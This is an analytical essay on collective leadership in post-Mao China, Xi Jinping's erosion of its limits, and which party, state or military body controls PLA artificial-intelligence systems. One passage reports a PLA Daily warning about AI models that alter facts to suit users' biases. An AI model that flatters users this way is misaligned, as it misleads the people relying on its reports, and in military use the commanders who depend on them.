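# Collective Leadership in China after Mao, Its Erosion under Xi Jinping, and Party Control of Military AI

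## How power is organised in China's party, state and army

The Communist Party of China has governed the People's Republic of China since 1949. It rules through three parallel hierarchies: the party's own organs, the offices of the state, and the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which despite its name includes the navy, the air force and the missile forces. Xi Jinping heads all three as general secretary of the party, president of the state, and chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

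Mao Zedong led the party until he died in 1976, and by then no institution could overrule him. His successors adopted term limits, retirement ages and collective leadership, in which a group of top leaders makes the major decisions and the party chief is only first among equals. Since 2012, Xi Jinping has removed or overridden most of those limits. Over the same period, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) has begun to test and buy artificial intelligence for tasks ranging from translating documents to steering drones. Control of these systems could lie with the chairman, the party's collective organs, or the professional officers who command the troops. Judging between these options requires knowing what the offices are and how people come to hold them.

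### From the party congress to the general secretary

On paper, the party elects its leaders from the bottom up. Under the *Constitution of the Communist Party of China* (English text published by Qiushi, 2023), a National Congress meets every five years and elects the Central Committee. In 2022, about 2,300 delegates attended and elected 205 full members. The Central Committee, which must meet at least once a year, elects the Politburo (24 people in 2022), the Politburo Standing Committee (seven) and the general secretary, who must come from the Standing Committee. Between the Central Committee's sessions, the Politburo and its Standing Committee exercise its powers, so they run the party for most of the year.

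The same articles also let the outgoing Central Committee shape the congress that elects its successor. It convenes the congress, fixes the number of delegates and sets the procedure for electing them. Ballots are secret, but the charter permits but does not require more candidates than seats. The timetable of 2022 is consistent with this influence from the top. The congress elected the Central Committee and closed on Saturday 22 October, and news items listed with EyeShenzhen's *Full text of Constitution of Communist Party of China* report that the new Standing Committee was elected and met the press the next day. In that time, the new Central Committee can hardly have done more than approve names that senior leaders had already settled.

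Within this small group, the Standing Committee matters most. Miller's *The 18th Central Committee Leadership with Comrade Xi Jinping as General Secretary* traces the design to 1956, when the Standing Committee made decisions and the larger Politburo ratified them. Rules from 1987 required the Standing Committee to report routinely to the Politburo, which then began to meet about once a month. The party had abolished Mao's old post of party chairman in 1982. The charter gives modest powers to the general secretary, who replaced the chairman as the party's head. He convenes the meetings of the Politburo and its Standing Committee, and presides over the Secretariat, the office that serves them both.

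The charter also forbids any member, whatever his position, to decide a major issue alone. Party committees must discuss such issues and vote. This rule is part of democratic centralism, the Leninist principle that members may argue before a decision but must all obey it afterwards. Yet Qiushi's text of the charter also requires every member to uphold Xi's position as the "core", a title for a leader whose authority exceeds that of his colleagues. Readers can therefore cite the charter as evidence of either one-man rule or rule by committee.

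### Two commissions with one membership

The Central Military Commission exists as both a party organ and a state organ, which almost always have the same members. Cliffipedia's *Chairman of the Central Military Commission (China)* gives the Chinese phrase for this arrangement, "one institution with two names". According to *Central Military Commission (China)*, a government body led the armed forces from 1949 to 1954 and the party had no separate supreme military organ; the party set up its own commission again in 1954.

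Formally, the party's Central Committee decides who sits on the party commission. Under China Daily's *Constitution of the People's Republic of China* (2018), the National People's Congress, the legislature of nearly 3,000 deputies, elects the state commission's chairman, approves the other members from his nominations, and can remove any of them, including the chairman. Between the legislature's yearly sessions, its standing committee, which is separate from the Politburo's, can approve further members, also on his nomination. In practice the state vote follows the party's choice, though the two commissions' membership can differ for a few months after a party congress, until the legislature meets the next spring.

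The state constitution makes the military commission's chairman "responsible to" the legislature, but it gives the legislature few tools to hold him to that. The State Council, China's cabinet, must report on its work. Deputies may put formal questions to it, and the legislature's standing committee may revoke its orders if they conflict with the law. For the commission, the constitution provides only a general power to oversee its work. The legislature does have one large military power on paper, which is to decide questions of war and peace.

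Since 2017 the Central Military Commission has had seven seats, for a chairman, two vice-chairmen and four ordinary members. Senior officers have filled the six seats below the chairman. The four ordinary members appointed in 2017 were the defence minister and the heads of the joint staff, political work and discipline inspection. Purges since 2023 have left several of these seats empty.

The chairman is normally the commission's only civilian because the party gives the post to its own leader, a politician. He confers the highest military ranks on others, but regulations bar him from receiving one. When there has been a second civilian, it has usually been the chairman's expected successor. Hu Jintao became a civilian vice-chairman in 1999 and Xi in 2010, and each later became chairman. The charter's chapter on the central organs does not require the general secretary to be the chairman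 as well, and in 1982 Deng Xiaoping chaired the commission while Hu Yaobang was general secretary. Miller dates the combination of the top party, state and military posts in one person to 1992 and 1993.

According to Cliffipedia, the commission's chairman is the only member of the Politburo Standing Committee with direct responsibility for the armed forces. He is also the only person who sits on both bodies. This complicates any claim that the party's leaders control the army together. The party and state constitutions put him in charge of all the commission's work, an arrangement the PLA calls the chairman responsibility system. The Standing Committee learns about military matters and conveys its wishes largely through him, although the commission's vice-chairmen have usually sat in the wider Politburo.

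### The party commands the gun

Under the doctrine behind these arrangements, the army belongs to the Communist Party and obeys it rather than the state or the army's own generals. The party's charter provides for "absolute leadership" over the PLA and requires party organisations inside the army to follow the Central Committee's instructions. In larger units, a committee of party members decides major questions, and a political commissar shares command with the military commander.

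The idea that the party must lead the army is almost as old as the army, which the party dates from an uprising at Nanchang on 1 August 1927. In December 1929, at Gutian in the south-eastern province of Fujian, Mao drew up a resolution for a party congress of the Red Army's Fourth Army. In *On Correcting Mistaken Ideas in the Party*, Mao (1929) listed "the purely military viewpoint" first among the errors, meaning the belief that soldiers exist to fight and should leave politics to others. He argued that the army was an instrument for political tasks and that the party had to lead it from within.

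The slogan comes from a speech of November 1938. Mao (1938), in *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*, first contrasted China with capitalist countries, where a communist party could work for years through parliament, trade unions and strikes before it took up arms. China had no parliament to use and no legal right to organise strikes. Rival armies had divided the country, groups with guns had power, and small parties without an army had got nowhere. The party therefore needed an army, but it also had to keep that army from becoming one more warlord's property, and so "the gun must never be allowed to command the Party".

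In a much less quoted part of the same passage, Mao said that Communists must never fight for personal military power. He named Zhang Guotao, a rival who had set up his own leadership in 1935 with the backing of his own troops, as the example to avoid. The doctrine in its first form therefore barred politicians from having private armies as well as generals from seizing power. In practice, though, Mao's personal authority grew alongside party control. The historian Gao Hua, cited in doc.surf's *Gutian Congress*, thought the Gutian meeting was crucial to Mao's rise because it brought him the explicit backing of the party centre. Xi went back to Gutian in 2014 with 420 military officials for a conference on political work and party control of the PLA.

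American and German soldiers serve the state. They owe loyalty to a constitution and take orders from whichever government lawfully holds office, so a party that loses an election also loses control of the army. In China no other party can take office, and in ordinary times it hardly matters whether the army serves the party or the state. It would matter if party and state organs issued different orders, or if the party's leaders were divided. An officer who believed in the doctrine of party control would then know that he must obey the party, but he could not tell from the doctrine alone who spoke for it.

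### Military AI and whom it answers to

Armies use AI in three broad ways, and the PLA is pursuing all of them. One is sorting intelligence. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied more than 9,000 AI-related procurement notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, including one for rapid translation of Ukrainian texts, documents and images.

Another use is decision support, in which software sorts information and proposes options to a commander, who makes the decision. The PLA's National University of Defense Technology developed a series of these systems called War Skull. In *Command Confrontation*, Kania (2025) lists it among systems meant to be tested in wargames and then gradually moved into operational use, though she notes that this move is only reported. The Central Military Commission runs the university directly, according to Tiền Phong's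 *Trung Quốc dạy cách đưa AI vào kịch bản tác chiến*, which puts at least one developer of command software directly under the commission's chairman.

AI can also operate weapons and the vehicles that carry them. One notice collected by Probasco and colleagues sought a system to control more than 80 airborne assets at once, over distances of more than 200 miles. The military parade of September 2025 already featured unmanned ground vehicles, aerial and underwater drones, and autonomous combat aircraft built to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*.

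These uses overlap. Software that picks out a ship in satellite images is sorting intelligence. If it then ranks the ship as a target, it is supporting a decision, and if it sends the ship's position straight to a missile battery, people may have very little left to decide.

The PLA uses the term "intelligentization" for building AI and autonomous systems into its weapons, planning and command. It follows mechanization (modern machinery) and informatization (networks and data), though the three overlap. Interest grew after 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat leading human players at the board game Go and, by Kania's account, set off a debate in the PLA about the future of command. Xi called for faster intelligentization at the party congress of October 2017. *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (Сизов, 2026) reports that he urged wider military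 use of AI and autonomous technology at a Politburo study session this July.

Bresnick (2024), in *China’s Military AI Roadblocks*, found that the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare, and judged the vagueness deliberate. A Japanese magazine article, Toyo Keizai's *中国軍が猛進する｢智能化戦争｣と新たに掲げる第3の作戦｢控制戦｣の実態*, likewise finds no definition in any law or white paper and uses one by Li Minghai, a professor at the PLA's National Defense University. Li defines it as a single integrated war across land, sea, air, space and the electromagnetic, cyber and cognitive domains, which an army fights with intelligent weapons and tactics to match. His definition does not cover who is in charge of the weapons.

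Whoever can authorise a military AI system's use, set its instructions, inspect it and switch it off controls it. Authorising means ordering the system into action or forbidding its use. The instructions include its goals, its limits and, most important here, which order to follow when two superiors disagree. Inspecting it requires access to its records and enough skill to tell whether an update has changed its behaviour. Switching it off requires the legal right and a working radio link.

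Different people may hold these powers. A regional commander might launch a swarm of drones, while engineers at a military university hold the code, a political officer reviews the logs, and the commission in Beijing can recall the swarm for as long as the communications link holds. Companies may also have some influence. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, from CSET, the Georgetown University centre where Probasco and her co-authors work, describes PLA requests to deploy commercial large language models, whose basic behaviour was trained outside the army. Only a disagreement among these groups would show whose power over the swarm counts for most.

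Answering to someone in this sense is also different from being to blame. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021) surveyed Chinese articles whose writers worried about how to assign responsibility for wartime acts among the many people who make and use an autonomous weapon. A court or party tribunal can decide who is to blame after the event, but control has to exist before and during it.

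### What outsiders can read

Three kinds of public evidence bear on these questions. The first is party and state rules, which establish who holds formal authority. The best examples are the party and state constitutions, which define offices precisely but contain little about how officeholders usually act.

Army newspapers and journals deal more directly with the subject. *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the PLA Daily warned of a "severe threat" from AI models that alter facts to suit their users' biases. *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) treats the newspaper's long-standing assurance that AI can't replace commanders as a promise it may no longer be able to keep. Articles like these show which worries the army is willing to print, but they are weaker evidence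 of policy. Pollpeter and Kerrigan, who took three-quarters of their 52 articles from PLA-affiliated publishers, caution that the ideas in them may not be official. Bresnick adds that authors may not know about the latest systems, may lack permission to discuss them, or may censor themselves, and that the state can remove whole publications.

Procurement notices are useful evidence because they were written to buy something, not to persuade anyone, but they have severe limits. The notices that Probasco and colleagues read were unclassified, mostly small and short-term, and included no major weapons systems. They have since disappeared from the internet, and the study leaves out references to individual documents, so a reader cannot easily check them. A notice also records only what a unit wanted, not whether anyone delivered it or whether it worked. Public displays have the opposite problem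 of understating development, which Kania thinks almost certainly goes well beyond what the PLA and its suppliers show.

No published party, state or army rule appears to specify whose orders a PLA system must rank first, and neither the party nor the state constitution mentions AI. The general rules require lower party organisations to defer to higher ones and the army's party organisations to follow the Central Committee, and they give the chairman overall responsibility for the commission's work. Software could fit these rules whether it put the chairman's orders above everything else or let the Central Committee overrule him. Classified regulations may settle the point. Since 2020 the PLA has worked under a trial outline for joint operations that outsiders know mainly from newspaper reports, and a rule for AI could likewise go unpublished.

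## The case that Deng's reforms set real limits on one leader

The belief that China's leaders limited their own power after Mao rests first on a speech Deng Xiaoping gave on 18 August 1980. Deng, by then the strongest figure in the leadership, was addressing an enlarged Politburo meeting about a reshuffle. Hua Guofeng, Mao's chosen successor, would hand the premiership to Zhao Ziyang, and Deng and several other veterans would step down as vice-premiers. Deng also asked how the party had allowed the Cultural Revolution (1966–76), Mao's decade of purges and street violence.

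### What Deng thought had gone wrong

Deng's *On the Reform of the System of Party and State Leadership* (1980) traces the problem to the party committees, which had taken over all power in the name of centralised leadership. Within each committee, a few secretaries, and above all the first secretary, came to "direct and decide everything". Most officials had no power to decide anything, and the few who did were overburdened and made mistakes. Those few also stayed in office for life, because the party had no proper rules for retiring or dismissing them.

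Deng blamed Mao's character less than the system around him. He argued that sound institutions could restrain bad people, while unsound ones could hamper good people or even push them in the wrong direction. Mao had once remarked that Stalin's abuses would have been impossible in Britain, France or the United States. Deng complained that Mao had understood this and still had not fixed the problem in China.

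Deng proposed in a speech that party committees settle major questions by majority vote, with the secretary having one vote like every other member. Government bodies would run government business without party committees issuing orders in their place. The party would write explicit rules on terms and retirement for officials at every level, and nobody would hold a leading post indefinitely. The Politburo endorsed the speech on 31 August.

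Deng said plainly that he wanted to strengthen the party's leadership, and he proposed no body outside the party that could overrule it. Shirk (2018) points out in *China in Xi’s “New Era”* that Deng always refused a Western-style separation of powers. The limits that followed were agreements among the party's leaders, and no court could enforce them. Deng himself didn't follow them. He removed two general secretaries, Hu Yaobang and Zhao Ziyang, and remained China's real leader for years after giving up his posts. Those who think the limits worked therefore look mainly at his successors, Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao.

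### Which offices had a limit

The best-known limit was in the 1982 state constitution, which allowed the president two terms. The presidency was the least powerful of the three top offices, and Shirk describes it as a mere title before 1989.

The rules were stricter for officials further down. According to Miller's *The 18th Central Committee Politburo*, the written retirement rules for ministers, provincial leaders and military officers, including the officers on the Central Military Commission, date to the 1980s. Gueorguiev's *Dictator's Shadow* (2018) puts the retirement age at 60 for lower-level leaders and 65 for the middle ranks. Shirk describes written rules that set five-year terms and limit officials to two terms in one post and three at one rank.

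No document set a term limit or retirement age for the general secretary, or for members of the Politburo or its Standing Committee as such. The chairman of the Central Military Commission had neither, as Nathan noted in *Authoritarian Resilience* (2003), although the generals who served under him on the commission had a written retirement rule.

| Office | Written term limit | Written retirement age | What happened under Jiang and Hu |
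|---|---|---|---|
| President | Two terms, from 1982 | None | Jiang left in 2003, Hu in 2013 |
| Ministers, provincial leaders, military officers | Two terms in a post, three at a rank | Yes, from the 1980s | Regular turnover |
| Politburo and Standing Committee | None | None | Customary age of 70 from 1997, 68 from 2002 |
| General secretary | None | None | Jiang left in 2002, Hu in 2012 |
| Chairman of the commission | None | None | Jiang left in 2004, Hu in 2012 |

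The customary age limit for the Politburo appeared in 1997. According to Nathan, its members agreed among themselves that nobody should start a new term after reaching 70. Jiang was already 71, so he declared a one-time exception for himself and promised to retire in 2002. The limit seemed to fall to 68 at that year's congress. The party announced neither rule, so Miller had to infer both from the ages of those who stayed and left.

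Both changes helped Jiang. The limit of 70 removed his rival Qiao Shi, and the limit of 68 removed Li Ruihuan, another senior leader he wanted gone. Many observers, including the political scientist Joseph Fewsmith, concluded that the age rules were used to win a power struggle. But a rule that one leader introduces for his own benefit may still bind the next, and the age limit seems to have done so. In 2007 Chinese media openly cited a "rigorous" rule of retirement at 68 and presented it as an example for the future.

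Miller then used the rule to make a forecast. Before the 2012 congress, she predicted that 14 of the 25 Politburo members would retire because of their age, including seven of the nine on the Standing Committee. According to the membership list that Cheng Li, a specialist on China's political elite, gives in Brookings' *Governance* (2016), all 14 left. Of the 11 members young enough to stay, ten kept their seats. The other was Bo Xilai, the party chief of Chongqing, who had fallen from power after his wife's involvement in a murder came to light. Miller was less accurate about promotions. Three of the eight people she had tentatively listed for the new Standing Committee did not get seats, and the committee shrank to seven members when she had expected nine. Promotions still depended on bargaining, even though age determined who retired. Shirk reports that even the 2017 congress applied the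 age limit of 68 strictly, although Xi thereby lost the services of Wang Qishan, who had run his anti-corruption campaign.

Party congresses also began to meet on schedule. Under Mao they met in 1945, 1956, 1969 and 1973, but since 1982 they have met every five years. In *Authoritarian Resilience Revisited*, an exchange with Nathan written after China abolished the presidential term limit, Fewsmith counts this as real progress, though he doubts most of the other claims. A fixed schedule matters because it sets a date by which the leadership must either change or explain why it hasn't.

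The last limit, which like the age limit was only a custom, concerned the choice of a successor. In 1992 Deng had Hu Jintao placed on the Standing Committee as its youngest member, ten years before he was due to take over, so Jiang could not pick his own heir. Xi joined the Standing Committee in 2007, five years before he was due to take over. Gueorguiev explains that this arrangement might restrain a leader because officials looking for a patron can turn to the leader's predecessor as well as to the leader. Shirk adds that a leader must also share the elite's loyalty with a successor chosen in advance.

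### How the Standing Committee worked

In December 1990 Deng told Jiang and the premier, Li Peng, that China's stability depended on the collective leadership of the Politburo, and especially its Standing Committee. A 2007 party document, quoted by Cheng Li, defined collective leadership as a division of responsibilities meant to prevent arbitrary decisions by a single top leader. The Standing Committee had seven members under Jiang from 1992 and nine under Hu.

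Each member of the Standing Committee had a portfolio. The tables in Miller's *The Politburo Standing Committee under Hu Jintao* list Hu as responsible for foreign relations and military affairs, and the premier, Wen Jiabao, as responsible for running the government. The other members were responsible for the legislature, the economy, the party's own organisation, party discipline, propaganda, internal security, and relations with groups outside the party. Four of the nine members were replaced in 2007, but the portfolios stayed the same.

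A Standing Committee member's portfolio gave him real authority. The leading small groups, which sit below the committee, coordinate policy across ministries and party departments. Standing Committee members headed some of the main groups under Jiang and all of them from 2002. A member could therefore speak for his field in the committee's discussions and then make sure that the bureaucracy carried out the decisions.

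The members were supposed to reach agreement, with the general secretary persuading his colleagues rather than instructing them. Hu Angang, a political economist and congress delegate whose books Miller summarises, describes members sharing information, arguing from different experience and deciding by majority where necessary. All of them then had to defend the decision in public. From 2004, the official news agency regularly published accounts of Hu Jintao reporting on the Politburo's work to the Central Committee.

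Some of this account describes the official ideal. Miller admits that outsiders have no reliable information on how often the Standing Committee met or how it made decisions. She works from public evidence, such as who chaired which group, who gave the main speech at which conference, and how state media described the leaders.

Those descriptions changed from Jiang to Hu. The media constantly called Jiang the "core" of the leadership, a title Deng had given him to strengthen his position after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989. They called Hu only general secretary and credited the new doctrines of his tenure to the "collective wisdom" of the Central Committee. "First among equals" therefore fits Hu better than Jiang, although Li applies it to both.

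The party also divided seats on the wider Politburo among institutions. In 2007, not counting the heads of the party, legislature, government and main advisory body, the party apparatus, the state and the provinces had six seats each, and the PLA and security services had three between them. The 2002 Politburo followed the same pattern. From 1987 the PLA never had more than two seats. Miller thinks this limit was meant to stop a general secretary from using the PLA as a base for dictatorship, as Mao had done. For the same reason, she thought a general was unlikely to join the Standing Committee. If he were close to the general secretary, the other leaders would start to worry.

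The division of labour kept the general secretary out of his colleagues' fields. But it also kept them out of his, including the army, which left one large gap in the limits on his power.

Shirk is blunt about the problems that collective leadership also caused. Committee members hesitated to criticise one another for fear of splitting the leadership, so they reached agreement by letting each colleague have what his bureaucracy wanted. Policies clashed, corruption spread, and neither Hu nor the rest of the committee stopped Bo Xilai from openly campaigning for promotion. This supports the claim that limits existed, because a general secretary with Mao's powers would hardly have put up with these problems for ten years. But Hu may simply have been a weak politician, and we cannot tell from his record alone which explanation is right.

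### Hu's succession in 2002

Nathan and Shirk both centre their case on the handover from Jiang to Hu. Vietnam's party had already changed leaders peacefully in 1991 and 1997, so Shirk goes too far in calling Jiang the first ruler of a communist state to leave office without dying or falling to a coup. But such a handover was new for China. Mao had destroyed two intended successors, Liu Shaoqi and Lin Biao. His third choice, Hua Guofeng, lost power to Deng, who then discarded two successors of his own.

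Nathan, a political scientist at Columbia University, had expected the regime to collapse after 1989, and he wrote his article to explain why it hadn't. His term for the explanation, "authoritarian resilience", became standard. He argued that authoritarian governments are usually fragile because personal power overrides rules, but that China's had survived by building institutions. Successions followed norms, merit counted for more in promotions, government bodies had more clearly separate roles, and citizens gained channels for complaint, such as lawsuits against officials.

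He listed several firsts in the succession. Jiang served his full term, and neither of his main rivals tried to unseat him. Jiang then left the party leadership when the age rule said he should, and was succeeded by a man he had not chosen. The outgoing premier, Zhu Rongji, recommended Wen Jiabao to replace him, and Wen got the post over Jiang's candidates. Retired leaders did not intervene. A secret Politburo resolution in 1987 had given Deng and two other elders the right to intervene in decisions, and they had used it in 1989, but the Politburo did not renew it for the next generation of retirees. The army had no say in the succession either.

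Nathan's explanation has two parts, the first of which is a long selection process. In 1980 Deng told senior leaders to look for capable officials around 40 years old, and in 1983 the party's personnel department drew up a list of the most promising. Hu and Wen both rose from this list. Five of the nine men on the 2002 Standing Committee were already full or alternate members of the Central Committee in 1982. By the time Jiang wanted to promote his friends, he had to choose from a small group of officials whose work had been tested over twenty years.

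The second part of Nathan's argument is a balance of power. No faction was strong enough to break the rules, and after Mao none of them much wanted to. Nathan wrote that the absence of anyone with supreme power helped to make the rules "self-reinforcing". This is the most important step in his argument and also the most open to challenge, because it makes the rules depend on no one holding supreme power, which they could not guarantee.

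Cheng Li rejects the label "authoritarian resilience", which he takes to mean a talent for resisting change, and says the party survived because it kept changing. Nathan's article also treats adaptability as a strength, so the two are closer than their labels suggest. Li describes the balance within the party as "one party, two coalitions". One camp formed around Jiang and later Xi, and included many children of senior officials. The other formed around Hu and Li Keqiang, Xi's first premier, and drew on people who had made their careers in the Communist Youth League. In 2012 the first camp took six of the seven seats on the Standing Committee, but the two camps split the other 18 Politburo seats evenly. In each of nine leading institutions, including the Central Military Commission, the top two posts went to different camps.

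Shirk also notes that the party slightly widened the vote on its top posts. Before the congresses of 2007 and 2012, the Central Committee held straw polls on the candidates. The results were secret and only advisory, but many people believe that Xi, the most powerful leader since Mao, became Hu's successor because he beat Li Keqiang in the 2007 poll.

Nathan's account warrants some caution because much of it rests on a Chinese-language book by Zong Hairen, which draws on internal party files that outsiders cannot inspect. Nathan also got one important thing wrong. He expected the age rule to make Jiang give up the chairmanship of the Central Military Commission in March 2003, and wrote that the senior officers who wanted Jiang to stay had been ignored. Jiang kept the post until 2004.

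That mistake lends the case some support. Jiang gave up the presidency, which had a written limit, and the post of general secretary, where he faced an age limit and his own promise. He stayed on only in the office that had never had a limit. If the rules had meant nothing, his departures would probably not have followed them so closely. The pattern is less reassuring about control of the army, since the one post without a limit was the one that commanded the troops.

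### Whether limits that Xi broke had ever been real

One objection is that Xi undid much of this, and that the limits were never real if the first leader who pushed hard could remove them. Miller and Li both underestimated him. In 2011 Miller wrote that no published rule obliged Xi to keep Hu's arrangements, but that he could not arbitrarily discard the precedents. In 2015 she still held that he was working within the system. A year later Li gave reasons to doubt that Xi could become another Mao or Deng: he had no revolutionary or wartime record, he had spent only one term on the Standing Committee before taking over, and the rival camp remained strong. Li also expected retirements in 2017 to reduce Xi's majority.

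Shirk gives a better answer, accepting that personal rule is back but arguing that the earlier limits were real. She thinks authoritarian systems cycle between personal and collective rule, so the arrival of a strongman in 2012 does not prove that there was one all along. Similarly, an unwritten custom kept American presidents to two terms from George Washington's retirement in 1797 until Franklin Roosevelt won a third in 1940, and Roosevelt's win does not show that the custom had never restrained anyone. The United States then wrote the limit into its constitution, which courts independent of the president's party could enforce, whereas China had no such courts.

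In his exchange with Fewsmith, Nathan argued instead that Xi had gathered power through existing institutions. Xi had used the party's discipline commission against his rivals, replaced generals using the chairman's accepted powers, and had the legislature amend the constitution to remove the presidential term limit. Nathan wrote that if Xi stayed on after 2022, it would be a single break in the age norm, not a general breakdown. But the 2022 congress broke the norm more than once, keeping both Xi, who was 69, and Zhang Youxia, a 72-year-old general, on the Politburo.

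In the same reply, Nathan gave up part of the original case. He now agreed that collective leadership had never been an institution in the sense of a procedure that everyone valued and nobody wished to change. It had existed because Deng, Jiang and Hu each faced other leaders strong enough to block them. If he is right, shared decision-making was mostly a by-product of that balance of power. The case is stronger for terms and retirement ages, which twice led a sitting general secretary to leave and produced departures that Miller could predict.

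The defenders can also point to Hu's failure to write a two-term limit for the general secretary into the party's charter, to match the one on the presidency. According to Shirk, his advisers had hoped he would. The limit might not have stopped Xi, who had the presidential limit repealed in 2018, but he would have had to publicly ask a party congress to remove it before he could take a third term.

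## The case that the limits never bound a strong leader

Critics of the institutional view doubt that a written limit on the general secretary would have constrained Xi for long. They argue that Deng's limits worked only on leaders too weak to break them. *Balances, Norms and Institutions* (Fewsmith 2021) sets out this argument most fully.

### Institutions, norms and balances

For Fewsmith, an institution is a widely accepted rule that is hard to change and that determines who becomes leader and how. A norm is closer to a habit, the way the party has always done something, and a leader can bend it more easily. A balance is how power is spread among senior people at a given time, rather than a rule. It shifts when the issues change, or when one of those people dies or falls from power.

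From outside, a balance of power can look the same as an institution. Two rivals who cannot remove each other will hold meetings, divide up appointments and compromise, much as they would if a rule required it. Observers can tell the two apart only when one rival becomes much stronger.

Fewsmith's test is therefore whether a third party can enforce the rule against the leader. In a constitutional state, courts and voters can do this. China's courts, legislature and discipline inspectors all work under the party that the leader heads. Fewsmith calls the result "false institutionalization", meaning that leaders push rules aside once the rules become inconvenient. The same problem would affect any limit on the chairman of the Central Military Commission. In Democracy Paradox's *Minxin Pei Warns China Has Descended into Totalitarianism* (2026), Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna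 College, says China would have needed an independent legal system, press and civil society to enforce its rules. Deng opposed all of these because they would have diluted the party's power.

Fewsmith also explains why even a well-meaning leader would push against the limits. He describes a new general secretary facing a Politburo of some 25 members, not all of them friendly. To be safe, or to get anything done, the leader needs allies in a few posts, including at the top of the party's General Office, its personnel and propaganda departments, the security ministries and the military commission. In his published debate with Nathan (Fewsmith and Nathan), he adds that the party governs by passing tasks down from level to level. Disloyal subordinates can quietly ruin a task, and they are surprisingly hard to dismiss. Each new leader therefore tries to replace other people's followers with his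 own.

### Deng, Chen Yun and the missing meetings

In the 1980s Deng shared power with Chen Yun, the party's senior economic specialist, who was much warier of the market than Deng. Chen had joined the Politburo more than a decade before Deng, but he lacked Deng's experience of the army and foreign affairs. Deng became the paramount leader, and Chen took a seat on the Standing Committee and ran the party's discipline commission.

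Their allies held overlapping posts. Zhao Ziyang was premier and headed the party's economic group, but he could not choose the head of the State Planning Commission, then the most important economic body. Hu Yaobang was general secretary and supposedly in charge of ideology, but a conservative ran the Propaganda Department. Hu got around this at a national congress of writers and artists in 1984. The personnel department normally decided the election in advance, but Hu told it not to, and many of the old guard lost their posts.

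This arrangement reflected who had survived the Cultural Revolution and expected a reward for it. Nobody had designed it to check Deng. It also sharpened the differences between reformers and conservatives as they moved further apart, and Fewsmith counts these tensions among the causes of the 1989 crisis.

Joseph Torigian, who studies power struggles in communist parties, doubts that Chen limited Deng much. In an article from late 2016, reproduced in CISAC's *China's leadership power increasingly concentrated*, he argues that China's leaders never came to terms with the lessons of the Cultural Revolution. In one of his examples, from 1987, Chen asked Zhao, who had just become acting general secretary, why the Standing Committee never met. Zhao knew that Chen wanted a chance to speak and that Deng wanted to give orders. He replied that he was only "a big secretary" and that they could meet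 once Chen had talked to Deng.

The rules requiring the Standing Committee to report regularly to the Politburo date from 1987. Deng, the most powerful man in China, gave up his seat on the committee that year, so the rules governed a body he no longer belonged to. A secret resolution on party elders still let him intervene in its decisions.

In The Strategist's *Xi’s house of cards* (2022), Minxin Pei writes that Deng disdained collective leadership and formal procedure, and seldom convened the Standing Committee because he did not want to give Chen Yun a platform. Instead, he led through private meetings with supporters, often in his living room. According to Pei, Deng broke the party's bylaws when he dismissed Hu Yaobang and Zhao Ziyang. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2025), Pei adds that the leadership deliberately left the rules on age and terms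 vague, and that the rules did not apply to Deng or the other ageing revolutionaries.

Pei and Torigian disagree about how much power Chen had. Pei thinks Deng had to negotiate with Chen and was not firmly in control until the Soviet Union fell. Torigian replies that Chen was so ill after cancer surgery in 1979 that he refused to plan more than two years ahead. When Deng and Chen clashed, Chen failed to stop Deng from adding special economic zones, freeing prices in 1988 or restarting reform in 1992. The missing meetings fit either account. Deng could evidently ignore the Standing Committee, but he probably would not have avoided it unless an argument there could have hurt him.

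Torigian also reinterprets Deng's speech of August 1980, on which much of the institutional case rests. Deng was then completing the defeat of Hua Guofeng and needed a principled reason for it. Zhao and the conservative ideologue Deng Liqun, who agreed on little else, both later described the speech as aimed at Hua. In October 1980, after strikes in Poland had produced the independent trade union Solidarity, the leadership stopped distributing the speech.

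By Torigian's account, Hua practised collective leadership more faithfully than Deng did. Hua had the Politburo discuss all his speeches, and he resigned rather than start another fight inside the party. Hu Yaobang later proposed that the top leaders should each have one vote and take turns running meetings. This was close to what Deng had demanded of party committees in 1980, but Deng rejected it. He held that any group of leaders is unreliable without a core.

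Neither Hua nor Zhao was a neutral witness. Hua was talking to a team preparing his official biography, and Zhao was under house arrest after Deng had removed him. Deng's motive in 1980 also doesn't settle what the speech achieved. Politicians often introduce rules to beat a rival, and the rules sometimes stay in force after the rivalry ends, as the retirement ages for lower officials did. Deng's remarks about the core are harder to dismiss because they are his own.

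Torigian told The Diplomat (2022) that Deng prevailed for several reasons, including the party's tradition of obeying its top leader, its strong taboo against factions, and Deng's ties to the army. The taboo made Fewsmith's problem worse, because without a third party only Deng's colleagues could have enforced a rule against him, and they would have looked like a faction if they had organised to do so.

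### Who chose Hu, and who surrounded him

In 1992 Deng, who no longer held any high office, put Hu Jintao in line to follow Jiang. In 1980 he had told the Italian journalist Oriana Fallaci that it was "feudal" for a leader to name his own successor. The party could not go on choosing the leader after next without another retired leader of Deng's stature. A contributor to LSE's China blog argued in 2022 that Deng's method could never have become a norm, because it denied each later leader the power to pick his own heir and would have created two rival centres of power.

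Fewsmith thinks Deng's choice of Hu survived partly because Qiao Shi held a grudge against Jiang, who had used the 1997 age limit to force him out. Qiao had run both the General Office and the personnel department and was in many ways the best qualified candidate to lead the party in 1989, but the leadership passed him over because he opposed the use of force that year. As he left in 1997, he told senior party members that Deng had designated Hu and that the Standing Committee had approved. After that, Jiang could hardly promote his trusted aide Zeng Qinghong over Hu. If this story is true, the succession that Nathan credits to norms owed a good deal to a defeated rival. But the evidence is thin. Fewsmith cites a 2013 article in Vision Times, an overseas Chinese outlet.

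Jiang could not replace Hu, so he surrounded him with allies. On 22 October 2002, shortly before the party congress, the state news agency announced that the party secretaries of Beijing and Shanghai would move to posts "at the centre". The congress then enlarged the Standing Committee from seven seats to nine and gave seats to both men, who were followers of Jiang. Their successors, also Jiang's men, joined the Politburo, because those two jobs normally carry a seat on it. Fewsmith counted six close allies of Jiang among the nine members of the new Standing Committee, and wrote that Hu had the position but not the power.

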